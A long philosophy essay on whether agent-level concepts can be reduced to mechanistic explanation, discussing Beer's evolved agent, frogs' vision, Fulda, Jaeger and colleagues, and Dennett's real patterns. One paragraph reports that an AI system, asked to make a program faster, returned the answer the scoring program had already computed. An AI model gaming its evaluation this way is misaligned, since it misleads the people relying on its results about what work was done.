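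McDowell's answer is that the environment tells the frog about flies, because its eyes let it notice them. This is also a metaphor, but it stands for the literal truth that the frog, unlike its brain, learns something about its surroundings. Light produces signals and the signals produce movements, but the signals mean nothing to the cells that pass them on. McDowell uses Dennett's term "syntactic engine" for such a device, which responds only to the structure of its signals. Animals, in contrast, are "semantic engines", because they become informed of facts.

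McDowell is content for scientists to keep describing the eye as if it informed the brain. Such descriptions help to explain how a frog can notice flies at all, which would be a mystery if the frog had nothing inside it but uniform jelly. He objects only when people take these descriptions to explain what noticing a fly *is*.

Enabling conditions differ from constitutive ones. Air enables a chess player to checkmate her opponent, since she would suffocate without it, but checkmate consists in a certain position of the pieces under the rules. For McDowell, working nerve cells enable a frog to see a fly, but the seeing consists in the frog's being in touch with something in its surroundings.

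McDowell uses this distinction to explain a misunderstanding about the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who held that animals take in features of their surroundings without processing information. Marr read this as a theory of how the visual system works, and thought Gibson had badly underestimated how hard the system's task is. McDowell thinks Gibson was describing what eyes do for an animal, so both could be right. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble agree, and add that no purely computational theory could account for an animal's ability to see something *as* food or *as* a predator.

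McDowell argues that nerve cells don't constitute the frog's seeing because they have only "as if" content, and real content made out of that would be fragile and problematic. A reductionist can answer that a frog's life consists in what its molecules do together, even though no molecule is alive. Similarly, signals that mean nothing to any cell may, in the right surroundings, together constitute a frog's seeing a fly. McDowell's argument works better against people who look for content only inside the head.

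McDowell also describes a case in which physiology corrects an agent-level description. After watching frogs, we might say that they notice bugs, but their eyes react to any small moving speck, so he credits a frog with noticing, at best, something bug-like. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble are less careful and write that a frog sticks out its tongue "to catch what it saw as a fly". If physiologists can revise our idea of what a frog is responding to, agent-level concepts may guide the search for causes and still be open to correction.

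### The environment as part of what the agent does

Suppose the seven sensory neurons of Beer's agent received exactly the inputs that a falling circle would produce, but there was no circle. The agent's neurons would work as usual and its body would make the same movements, but it would catch nothing. A circle is a cause of the agent's movements, and it is also part of what catching a circle is. For this reason, de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble give the environment a constitutive role as well as a causal one. They want the relevant features of the environment to count as part of an agent's description, "rather than as some sort of appendix".

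They extend this from catching to perceiving, knowing and thinking. Their position is a radical form of externalism, the view that what an agent perceives or aims at depends partly on its environment. On their view, to speak of a mind is to describe, very abstractly, how an agent and its environment interact, and the mind is not inside the agent at all.

Externalism lets them reject both representationalism and eliminativism. In their account, people become representationalists because they start from the intuition that thinking happens inside us and infer that it must work on inner representations. Eliminativists who give up on cognition because they find no such representations also assume that cognition would have to be inside the agent. Someone who drops this assumption can accept that no neuron in Beer's agent stands for a circle and still say that the agent perceives one.

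De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble think that Beer kept a remnant of the assumption, and cite his phrase "the mind/brain alone" as a sign of it. But Beer used the phrase to say that we cannot properly study cognitive behaviour as a product of the mind/brain alone, and he also wrote that we can no longer see cognition as limited to an agent's head. He was already close to externalism, so their diagnosis fits other critics of representation better.

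Externalism doesn't rule out reduction either. A sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, so an identical burn caused by a lamp is not a sunburn. We can't tell the two apart by examining the skin, but we can explain sunburn completely in terms of skin, sunlight and how they interacted. A reductionist could say that catching a circle is likewise a relation between a body, its neurons and a falling object, all of which appear in Beer's sixteen equations. Externalism does rule out reducing agent-level concepts to what is inside the agent, but eliminativists never proposed to leave out the environment.

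### Beer's agent without its introduction

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble begin their reading of Beer with how he presents his work. Beer introduces an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, then explains how it does so without mentioning any internal representation of either shape. But he is explaining the agent's ability to tell the shapes apart, so his description of what he is explaining still uses the concepts of a circle and a diamond, even though the explanation itself does not.

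De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble add a thought experiment in which someone tries to make sense of the agent's behaviour from the equations and their analysis alone, without the short description at the start. They think it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to see that all this complexity served to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

They probably underestimate such a reader. With the equations and a computer, she could drop objects of many widths and plot where the agent ended up. She would find that it responds mainly to width, which someone who had read only the short description would not expect.

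But she could not find out that ending up under a circle is a success. The same equations would describe an agent that was supposed to catch diamonds and nearly always failed. Beer himself needs a standard of success. He calls the agent's occasional avoidance of a circle an example of "errors in dynamics", although the agent obeys its equations exactly whether or not it catches the circle. He also grants that the agent has "dynamics for a purpose". De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble are therefore right that the equations leave something out.

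It is less clear that what the equations leave out concerns the agent. Circles do not feed the agent, nor do diamonds hurt it. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble ask us to think of circles as food, but a circle is good for this agent only in the sense that Beer's scoring rule rewarded its ancestors for catching circles. Someone who knew the equations and the scoring rule could tell what counts as a mistake without supposing that the agent aims at anything.

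De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble anticipate a related objection, that a simulated agent calls for agent-level concepts only because its designer modelled it on real agents. They reply that they take the simulation as seriously as Beer does. They argue that an environment matters only through its effects on the agent and the agent's effects on it, and that a simulation could in principle reproduce all the relevant effects. This is a good reason to learn from simulations, but it does not show that catching circles matters to the simulated agent.

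Beer comes close to de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's view when he writes that an agent creates the classes it sorts things into by responding to some differences and not to others. If his agent had evolved to catch both shapes, it would have had to ignore the small differences between them. So the relevance of a feature does depend on the agent, as de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble say, but Beer discovered which features were relevant to his agent by varying the objects and recording what it did.

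### How agent-level description differs from evolved function

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble want to keep agent-level description separate from evolved function, though the first might be just another name for the second if selection sets the standard of success. An explanation by evolved function is historical and covers why one trait won out over others, while a personal-level explanation gives an individual's reasons for doing something now. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that evolutionary history can explain what makes mental content correct or mistaken. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble are not convinced that her argument lets us do without the personal level, but they don't argue against it in detail.

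Organs and cells have functions too, but agent-level explanations apply only to a whole agent and pick out what matters to it in its current situation.

Beer's agent has no reasons, so de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble explain one of its movements by its history and its present situation. They write that the agent moved left because it was selected to catch circles and one was falling to its left. For a person, they would give a reason instead, such as John's wanting milk.

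DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the explanation of the agent's movement and ask why we should call it agent-level, since it refers only to selection, a circle and a direction. The mechanism already explains the particular movement. This answers the objection that selection explains only a general tendency, and that we have to know what is relevant to the agent now to explain this movement. If agent-level description is to be more than a convenient combination of selection and mechanism, someone has to say what else it contains. For people, reasons would be an obvious candidate.

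### The answer to Braitenberg's vehicles

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble promise to answer the challenge from Braitenberg's vehicles by showing that even the simplest agents deserve ecological and functional explanations, which relate them to their surroundings and to what their behaviour is for. They also promise to show that personal-level explanations must eventually replace these as systems become more complex. They never mention the vehicles again, so we have to infer their answer from what they say about Beer's agent.

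An ecological explanation of the vehicle that turns away from lamps would pick out the lamp as the thing in the room that matters to the vehicle, and would ignore the colour of the walls. Someone who had only the wiring diagram, and did not know that the sensors respond to light, could not tell that the vehicle avoids lamps. That is a reason to include the lamp in the explanation, but a mechanistic explanation can include it too.

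A hand-built vehicle is harder to explain functionally because it has no history of selection. For the same reason, de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble do not commit to calling it an agent.

The claim that personal-level explanations will take over in complex systems raises another difficulty. Elsewhere, the paper uses "agent-level" and "ecological" for the same kind of explanation. If the two are the same, the simplest agents already have an agent level, and it is unclear what has to be replaced as they become more complex. But a footnote suggests that functional and ecological explanations also work at the subpersonal level. In that case, although a vehicle or Beer's agent deserves an ecological explanation, it may not need an agent-level one.

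### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument from circularity is valid only if "depends on" means the same thing in steps 3 and 4, which is doubtful.

The chemists who discovered that water is H₂O needed the concept of water to decide what to analyze. Their discovery depended on the concept in that sense, but the formula is not circular, because it refers only to hydrogen and oxygen. It would have been circular if it had included water as one of water's components.

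Steps 1 and 2 concern how we pick out the relevant features, so they support only the kind of dependence that caused no problem for the chemists. Step 4 is plausible only if the concept reappears in the finished explanation. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble would therefore need to show that agent-level concepts remain in the explanation after we have used them to pick out the relevant features. Their statement that causal relations "could only be grasped" once we understand what is relevant to the agent does not show this, because it is about how we come to understand the relations.

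Step 2 also has a problem. Geologists who explain an eruption ignore nearly everything around the volcano too, and they do not have to think of the volcano as an agent. A feature can be relevant to a system just by making a difference to what the system does. To be relevant to an agent in the sense de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble need, the feature must bear on something the agent seeks, avoids or requires.

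They consider a similar objection in a footnote, that by their reasoning we would need agent-level concepts even for a thermostat. They answer that they are committed only to treating the products of adaptive evolution as agents. But none of the five steps mentions evolution, so if the argument works for a frog, it should also work for a thermostat.

### Three ways of needing agent-level concepts

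Some version of the dependence claim may still be true. When de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble say that we need agent-level concepts to explain behaviour mechanistically, they could mean that we need these concepts to discover the mechanism, to state what it explains, or to say what the causal relation is.

Perhaps researchers need agent-level concepts to *discover* mechanisms. Lettvin and colleagues knew what frogs eat before they chose what to show them, and they might not have thought of dangling small dark objects otherwise. This would not support either of de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's conclusions, because researchers could still discard the concepts once they had found the mechanisms. But it would be a practical reason to keep the concepts while there are mechanisms left to discover, and so to reject the advice to discard them now. The reason would be weaker if researchers could find the same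 causes by other methods.

We may also need the concepts to state what is to be explained. Whether something counts as a working part of a mechanism depends on what we want the mechanism to explain. Removing interneuron 10 from Beer's agent hardly changed how well it avoided diamonds but made it noticeably worse at catching circles, so the neuron matters much more in an explanation of catching than in one of avoiding. Clark's commentary on Beer's paper, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, describes the paper as an attempt to begin using dynamical approaches to explain behaviour that seems, at least on the surface, to suit more traditional methods. Readers need to know what the agent could do to see the point of that attempt.

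This reading supports a modest form of de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's step 3, since a mechanistic explanation of *catching* uses the concept of catching, if only to say what is being explained. But it does not support step 5. We need the concept of light to say what the electromagnetic theory of light explains, yet physicists still reduced light to electromagnetic radiation. Similarly, a reductionist who wants to explain catching has no reason to avoid the word.

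Eliminativists have more to answer, but they can replace the question with one that doesn't refer to catching. They can ask why the final distance between the agent and an object is usually small when the object is less than about 33 units wide. They can answer this using Beer's equations, also without referring to catching. But an eliminativist who does this can no longer claim to have explained how the agent catches circles. She has to say that there was nothing more to explain, and her explanation doesn't support that claim.

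On the strongest reading, relevance to the agent is part of the causal relation itself. A complete description of the causes would then have to mention what the agent seeks or needs, and both conclusions would follow, unless someone could explain seeking and needing in other terms. This is also the hardest reading to defend. Beer blocked a connection between two neurons just as a circle came close, and the agent missed it. Blocking the connection would have had the same effect on the agent's movements even if nobody had ever thought of them as catching.

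The reading would be more plausible if an agent responded to things that have nothing in common except their relevance to it. The main examples are not like this. Frogs respond to small dark things that move, and Beer's agent mostly responds to width, so scientists can specify the relevant feature in both cases without mentioning what the agent wants. By contrast, John will drive to a supermarket, a corner shop or a neighbour's house for milk, and these places need not share any shape, size or colour that would explain why he goes there. They are alike in that he thinks he can get milk there. But that explanation appeals to his reasons, and de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble wanted an argument that works equally well for agents that have none.

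## The stronger claim that an organism's agency cannot be reduced to mechanism

John's reasons explain why a supermarket and a neighbour's house are both relevant to him when he wants milk. A bacterium has no reasons, but some biologists and philosophers think things can still be relevant to it, because it has to keep itself alive. They hold that all organisms have goals of their own, and that an account of an organism's parts can't fully explain how it finds what matters to those goals. If they are right, agent-level concepts describe something that mechanistic explanations leave out, as well as helping scientists discover mechanisms and say what mechanisms explain.

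### The environment as it matters to an animal

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for an animal's surroundings as they matter to that animal. His best-known example is a tick waiting on a twig. She lets go when she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a patch with little hair and starts to feed. The colours of the forest and the birdsong don't affect what she does.

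J. J. Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer a particular animal, for good or ill. The surface of a pond affords support to a pond skater but not to a dog. Affordances depend on the animal as well as its surroundings, but they are not a matter of opinion. In 1984, the psychologist William Warren calculated that people can climb a step without using their hands only if it is no higher than about 0.88 times their leg length. Someone with 85-centimetre legs can therefore climb a 70-centimetre step this way (70/85 = 0.82), but someone with 75-centimetre legs cannot (70/75 = 0.93). When Warren showed pictures of stairs to tall and short people, both groups put the limit at nearly the same ratio.

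Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, compare a porpoise with a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs. For the paramecium, water is like syrup, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices this stickiness but has to deal with the way water flows around a large, fast body, which is why its streamlined shape and flippers help. Physicists describe the difference with the Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity:

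Re = speed × length / kinematic viscosity

The kinematic viscosity of water is about one millionth of a square metre per second. A paramecium 0.2 millimetres long that swims at 1 millimetre per second has a Reynolds number of about 0.2. For a porpoise 1.5 metres long that swims at 2 metres per second, the number is about 3 million. If both stopped swimming, the porpoise would glide on, but the paramecium would come to rest within about a hundredth of its length.

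Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance is "transjective", meaning that it arises from the interaction between the animal and the water and belongs to neither alone. The example supports this, but a glass bead the size of a paramecium would stop just as abruptly, and stopping is a problem only for something that needs to get somewhere. Physics already explains why the same water affects different bodies differently, so the argument for irreducible agency has to rest on needs and goals.

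### Theories of objects and theories of agents

Jaeger's co-author Denis Walsh argued in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015) that biology needs a different type of theory from physics. In an object theory, such as Newton's theory of the planets, scientists specify the possible states of objects and the laws that govern them. The objects' movements follow from these laws and their starting positions, and nothing the objects do changes the laws. In an agent theory, scientists explain what an agent does by its goals, its repertoire of possible actions and the affordances it encounters. The agent's own activity changes those affordances, as when a beaver builds a dam and then has a pond to swim in.

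Things that are not agents can also change the conditions they respond to. A river cuts a valley, which then directs the river. In Beer's equations, the simulated agent's movements change what its rays detect, which changes how it moves next. Feedback between a system and its surroundings fits into either type of theory, so Walsh's distinction depends on whether goals explain anything.

Fermín Fulda applied this approach to bacteria in *Natural Agency* (2017). He argued that if only thinkers can be agents, bacteria must be either automata or thinkers, and neither description fits. Bacteria adjust to changing conditions too well to be automata, but they lack the open-ended flexibility of thinkers. Fulda concluded that agency doesn't require thought. A bacterium is an agent because it responds to its surroundings as affordances, and more sophisticated organisms have the same capacity to a higher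 degree.

This is a good reason not to credit bacteria with thoughts just because they behave flexibly. Whether it also counts against mechanistic explanation depends on what "automaton" means. A device that always responds to a stimulus in the same way is a poor model of a bacterium, but also of a chess computer, whose reply to a move depends on the rest of the game. If an automaton is anything whose behaviour results from the organisation of its parts, flexible behaviour doesn't show that bacteria are not automata.

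### Fulda's two tests

In his later paper, Fulda sets two tests for a scientific account of agency. The account has to locate agency among physical causes by specifying, in non-agential terms, what makes agency possible in a physical system. It also has to show that agency is indispensable because goals explain something that physical causes do not.

To show that goals are indispensable, Fulda considers a cheetah that turns left while chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had gone right, the cheetah would have turned right. The cheetah's behaviour depends on what it needs to do, in the circumstances, to reach its goal. Fulda follows Aristotle in calling this relation "hypothetical necessity", and thinks we can test for it by intervention. If we change either the circumstances or the goal and keep the other fixed, the animal's behaviour should change accordingly. A goal also gives us a standard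 for judging behaviour, since turning right would be the wrong response when the gazelle goes left.

Fulda argues that a mechanistic explanation misses this pattern. It may show which pathway made a bacterium swim towards glucose, but not that the bacterium would have used another if that one had failed. This is true of an explanation that covers only what actually happened, but a fuller mechanistic explanation would include the alternative pathways and what activates them. Engineers can work out from a guided missile's sensors and steering how it would have responded if its target had turned the other way. Fulda agrees that missiles are goal-directed, but distinguishes them from organisms because designers give missiles their goals. The pattern in the cheetah's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that mechanisms can't explain it.

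Fulda applies his tests to two accounts of agency. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio explain agency by how organisms maintain themselves. According to Fulda, they locate agency among physical causes but treat goals as just another kind of cause. Walsh preserves the special role of goals but doesn't specify what physically makes something an agent. He defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another, so his account doesn't sharply distinguish agents from other things. Fulda proposes combining the accounts, using Walsh's to say what agency is and Moreno and Mossio's to explain how organisms come to have it.

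Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Physicists can describe how honey flows without following its molecules, and liquids made of very different molecules can resist flow in the same way. Cheetahs, amoebae and white blood cells all chase things, though by very different mechanisms. Fulda thinks agency, like viscosity, is a pattern of behaviour that we should not define by the mechanism that produces it.

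The comparison with viscosity is a good argument against dropping a concept just because many mechanisms can produce what it describes. But viscosity is also an example of successful reduction. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell used the motion of molecules to predict that a gas's viscosity should hardly depend on its density, and his experiments later confirmed this surprising result. Physicists can also measure a liquid's viscosity in one apparatus and use it to predict how the liquid will flow in another. Biologists have no comparable measure of agency, so the analogy doesn't show that we already have an indispensable concept of agency, only what one might be like.

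### Can a whole organism be a cause?

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that organisms as wholes can cause things. They consider three reasons for doubt. The surroundings might determine everything an organism does. One of its parts, such as a circuit in its brain, might do all the causal work. Or its smallest physical components might fix everything that happens at larger scales. Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria that together would answer these doubts, and think that organisms can meet them to different degrees:

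| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | The system has a physical boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings. |
| Persistence | The system lasts through time. An organism's pattern of activity lasts even as its material changes. |
| Endogenous activity | Some of what the system does starts inside it. |
| Holistic integration | The parts influence one another so much that no single part determines what the system does. |
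| Low-level indeterminacy | The present state of the smallest components does not completely determine the next. |
| Multiple realisability | Different arrangements of the components can have the same higher-level effect. |
| Historicity | Evolution and learning explain why the system responds as it does. |
| Agent-level normativity | Things can be good or bad for the whole system. |

Endogenous activity is convincing evidence against the claim that an organism's surroundings determine everything it does. Potter and Mitchell cite brain-imaging research in which task-specific activity was typically only 1 to 2% of the background activity in the relevant areas. An animal's response to a stimulus therefore depends heavily on what its brain is already doing. But endogenous activity alone doesn't show that agency can't be reduced to mechanism, because a clock also keeps itself going for a while,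 and its parts explain its movements.

One of Potter and Mitchell's examples of holistic integration is the pathway that connects a bacterium's receptors to the flagella that propel it. The cell's metabolic state affects this pathway, so a bacterium may respond differently to the same chemical at different times. They infer that we can't single out the pathway as the cause of the bacterium's behaviour. However, we can add the metabolic reactions to the mechanism, much as DiFrisco and Gawne added the tissue around a stem cell. Experimenters can still test what each part of this larger mechanism contributes.

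Potter and Mitchell have a better argument against the idea that only the smallest components cause anything. Suppose a nerve cell fires if at least three of its five inputs are active at about the same time. Of the 32 possible patterns of input, 16 make the cell fire. Replacing one set of three active inputs with another makes no difference, but reducing the number from three to two does. Whether the cell fires therefore depends on how many inputs are active, not on which ones.

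This shows that a higher-level fact can be the relevant cause, but the number of active inputs is still a fact about part of the animal. The argument also works for an electronic circuit with fully deterministic components, so it doesn't support the demand for low-level indeterminacy. Potter and Mitchell recognise that an organism might still be controlled by patterns of activity in its parts. They answer that these patterns have effects because of what they *mean* to the organism, and that its history gives them this meaning. For example, a bacterium approaches a food chemical because its ancestors benefited from doing so. DiFrisco and Gawne would agree, but say that natural selection then explains the response without appealing to the organism's agency.

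### The argument that no algorithm can find what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues draw a sharper line between organisms and everything else. They use the statistician L. J. Savage's distinction between a "small world", in which the possibilities are fixed in advance, and a "large world", in which they are not. Chess is a small world because its rules specify every legal position and move. An algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, works only in a small world. An organism lives in a large world and has to find out what is relevant before it has a well-defined problem to solve. Jaeger and colleagues call this "relevance realization", and we can set out their argument like this:

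1. An algorithm can solve a problem only if something has already specified the starting state, the goal, the available actions and the features to consider.
2. Nobody can specify in advance all the features that might become relevant to an organism.
3. If an algorithm selected the relevant features, this selection would be another problem that something had to specify first, and so on without end.
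4. What is relevant depends on goals, and only systems that produce and maintain themselves have goals of their own.
5. Organisms do find what is relevant.
6. So no algorithm can completely capture how they do it.

The problem in step 2 is that, according to Jaeger and colleagues, there is no fixed list of features for an organism to consider, because organisms keep finding new uses for things. A stone can provide shade or a hiding place, and a song thrush can use it as an anvil for breaking snail shells. The relevant features have no general property in common from which we could work out the next one. This goes beyond the difficulty of having many combinations to check. If an animal could notice 30 features and had to choose which to consider, there would be 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. That is far too many to check one by one, but the list of features would be fixed.

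People often handle large numbers of possibilities with heuristics, simple rules that usually work well enough. For example, a player who wants to catch a high ball can keep her eyes on it and adjust her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. She can then ignore the wind and the ball's spin. Jaeger and colleagues reply that appealing to heuristics presupposes what it is supposed to explain. To use the gaze rule, the player must already have recognised that there is a ball to catch.

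They accept that a computer can partly imitate the process but deny that it could reproduce the process completely. They also extend the claim from people to bacteria, which makes it much harder to defend.

### Where the regress stops

The regress in step 3 starts only if every selection of features depends on an earlier selection. Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that we act intelligently by first consulting a rule. Choosing which rule to consult can also be more or less intelligent, so we would need another rule for that choice, and another for choosing that rule. Ryle concluded that we can act intelligently without consulting a rule first, but a mechanism could still enable us to do so.

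A bacterium has receptors that respond to certain chemicals and are unaffected by most other molecules, so it likewise doesn't survey the water and then decide to consider glucose. Jaeger and colleagues describe such responses as habits that evolved by trial and error over countless generations. They still count this as relevance realization, but if it is, the regress ends with an inherited mechanism.

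Learning can also start from inherited biases. In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. The rats they then made ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the rats they shocked avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. The rats were already disposed to connect illness with taste and pain with sights and sounds, which shows that finding what is relevant need not begin with an unlimited search. The experiment doesn't explain how a person realises that something completely unfamiliar matters, which remains a difficult question.

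Jaeger and colleagues could reply that evolution first had to find the relevant features, and that nobody could have listed them in advance. But mechanical processes can find features that nobody has listed. In an experiment described in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to connect transistors into a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. Some circuits scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The experimenters had not included radio waves in the problem, but selection made them relevant because the circuits were physical objects exposed to them.

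Relevance realization may be a mechanism even if it is not an algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues' argument is about algorithms, but a mechanistic explanation does not have to treat a system's parts as carrying out a computation. An evolved radio, for example, is still a mechanism even if the possibilities available to it came from its physical surroundings and not from a program. Beer and Harvey studied the mechanisms of behaviour while doubting that brains work like computers.

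The claims about algorithms also look doubtful in 2026. Jaeger and colleagues wrote that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that their rules do not already contain, explicitly or implicitly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling them the rules or goals. The best systems scored below 1% at its release, but newer systems did much better within a few months. In 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, instead found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated. The testers had not meant the scoring program to be part of the problem.

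Jaeger and colleagues could say that the developers supplied the underlying goals and that the systems only imitate relevance realization. But if they would say this no matter what a system did, their claim is about what has its own goals, not about which problems an algorithm can solve.

### Incompleteness and circular causes

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel's first theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Every such system has a statement about numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether we should be surprised that we can't completely formalise the world if we can't even do this for mathematics.

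This is only an analogy, and a weak one. A bacterium can find food without deciding every statement of arithmetic. To use the theorem against algorithms, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that organisms can do something no formal system can, and the theorem is not about organisms.

We can also know completely how something works without being able to prove or predict everything it will do. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square on an endless grid is either alive or dead, and a simple rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule explains every change on the grid, yet no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

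Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computer model can completely capture an organism, because its parts produce one another. An enzyme helps make the components of a cell, but the cell has to make the enzyme. Each process needs the others already running, so it is hard to see how any could start.

Circular dependence does not in itself prevent computation. Suppose substance A helps to produce substance B, and B helps to produce A. If a and b are their amounts, a simple model would be:

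da/dt = 2b/(1 + b) − a

db/dt = 2a/(1 + a) − b

If both amounts are zero, they stay at zero, because each substance is produced only when the other is present. If both are 0.1, each is produced at a rate of about 0.18 and lost at a rate of 0.1, so both increase until they settle at 1. A computer can calculate this in small steps, even though each substance depends on the other.

A living cell is far more complicated, and Rosen meant a more abstract kind of circularity. But in 2009, Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed it in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical language for computation. They concluded that this circularity does not, in principle, prevent simulation, though they allowed that other properties of living things might. Rosen's result is therefore too disputed to support a conclusion about all organisms.

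### Self-maintenance as a mechanism

Step 4, the only part of the argument that remains, is the claim that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own. Moreno and Mossio explain self-maintenance in terms of constraints, which are things that direct a process without being used up by it. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and is unchanged at the end. In a cell, the constraints depend on one another. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, enzymes help to make the membrane, and other enzymes help to make those enzymes. Moreno and Mossio call this "closure of constraints". A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting wax that rises through the wick, but the flame does not make the wick.

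Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system that maintains itself in this way has at least one goal, which is to keep doing so. From this they derive a minimal standard for its behaviour, that "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". Glucose is relevant to a bacterium because it helps the bacterium meet this standard. The account excludes many of the spurious goals that troubled DiFrisco and Gawne, such as an animal's supposed goal of dying. It also explains why catching circles doesn't matter to Beer's agent, which will last just as long if it misses them.

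But this is a strange reason to say that mechanisms can't explain agency, because membranes, enzymes and the way they depend on one another are the parts, activities and organisation that a mechanistic explanation describes. Jaeger and colleagues object that some causes, such as the chemical conditions inside the cell, exist only at the level of the whole. Yet the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane is also a property of a larger system than any one ion channel, and Hodgkin and Huxley included it in a mechanistic explanation.

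Jaeger and colleagues say that explanations by goals tell us why an organism does something, while causal explanations tell us how. But they also follow Rosen in identifying an organism's purpose with the sum of the causes by which it produces itself. If the purpose and those causes are the same thing, they have reduced goals to a pattern of causes, as physicists reduced light to electromagnetic radiation. Bacteria would still seek glucose, but their seeking would be the operation of a self-maintaining mechanism.

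Fulda thinks this reduction fails. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed to reach its goal, but it will usually survive. Survival therefore seems too crude a standard for everything animals try to do. Defenders can reply that catching insects *contributes* to survival, even if no single insect is essential. That reply doesn't help with male *Antechinus*, which pursue females so frantically that they soon die. If staying alive were their only goal, their mating would be a mistake. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) dealt with reproduction by treating successive generations as parts of one self-maintaining system, but then the standard of success no longer comes from the individual male.

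It is also unclear how self-maintenance creates a standard at all. A flame will go out unless it gets oxygen, but it doesn't follow that it *ought* to get oxygen or that going out is a failure. Jaeger and colleagues answer that an organism, unlike a flame, makes the constraints it depends on, and has a reason to act because it can perish. But many things can perish without having reasons to act. Jaeger and colleagues still need to explain why producing its own parts makes survival good for a system, when staying alight isn't good for a flame.

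## Views that keep both kinds of explanation

We can deny that agency is irreducible and still want to keep agent-level concepts. Perhaps a full account of a bacterium's chemistry would leave nothing out, but biologists might still have good reason to say that the bacterium seeks glucose. Philosophers and biologists have defended this position in several ways, each of which means giving up something that eliminativists or their opponents wanted.

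### Dennett's real patterns

If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that she will duck, because you assume she sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit her. Nobody could predict this by following the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from her eyes to her muscles. Dennett called the first method the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. In the design stance, we rely on what a thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. In the physical stance, we rely only on the laws of physics.

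The intentional stance usually works, and Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that it could not do so unless people's behaviour had a pattern. He explained what makes a pattern real with six pictures, each of ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, so that the rows together formed five black squares. Random noise changed some of the dots.

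We could send someone an exact copy of a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called this list the bit map. If the dots roughly form black squares, we could instead describe the squares and then list the dots that don't fit. Dennett defined a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

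How much we save depends on the noise. It takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If 1% of the dots are wrong, we can list all nine exceptions in 90 bits. At 10% noise, the same method would need 900 bits and save nothing. A better code takes advantage of the fact that exceptions are rarer than dots that fit. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong, the best possible code needs on average about H(p) bits for each dot:

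H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the noise levels in Dennett's pictures, this gives:

| Noise | Dots that don't fit | Bits needed to specify them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

We also need a few dozen bits to describe the squares. The squares are therefore a real pattern even when a third of the dots are wrong, although describing them saves very few bits. At 50% noise the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the picture. Geometry Matters reproduces a similar series that the philosopher Tyler Millhouse made with a checkerboard. Each picture takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The clearest compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next ones to 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest not at all.

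Behaviour can contain patterns of the same kind. Suppose we recorded where Beer's agent ended up after each of 10,000 falling objects. The sentence "It catches objects less than about 33 units wide", followed by a list of exceptions, would be much shorter than the full record, and the exceptions don't make the pattern unreal.

### Realism or convenience?

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and his critics disagreed about what this implied. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were real. Dennett himself thought physicists have reason to take centres of gravity seriously because these points help to describe real forces, unlike the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost.

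He also used Conway's Game of Life. Nothing on its grid moves, but a group of five live squares called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. By keeping track of gliders, we can predict much of what happens without calculating the state of every square, though stray live squares may make the prediction wrong. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar patterns. An observer who realised what it was could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of working through trillions of squares.

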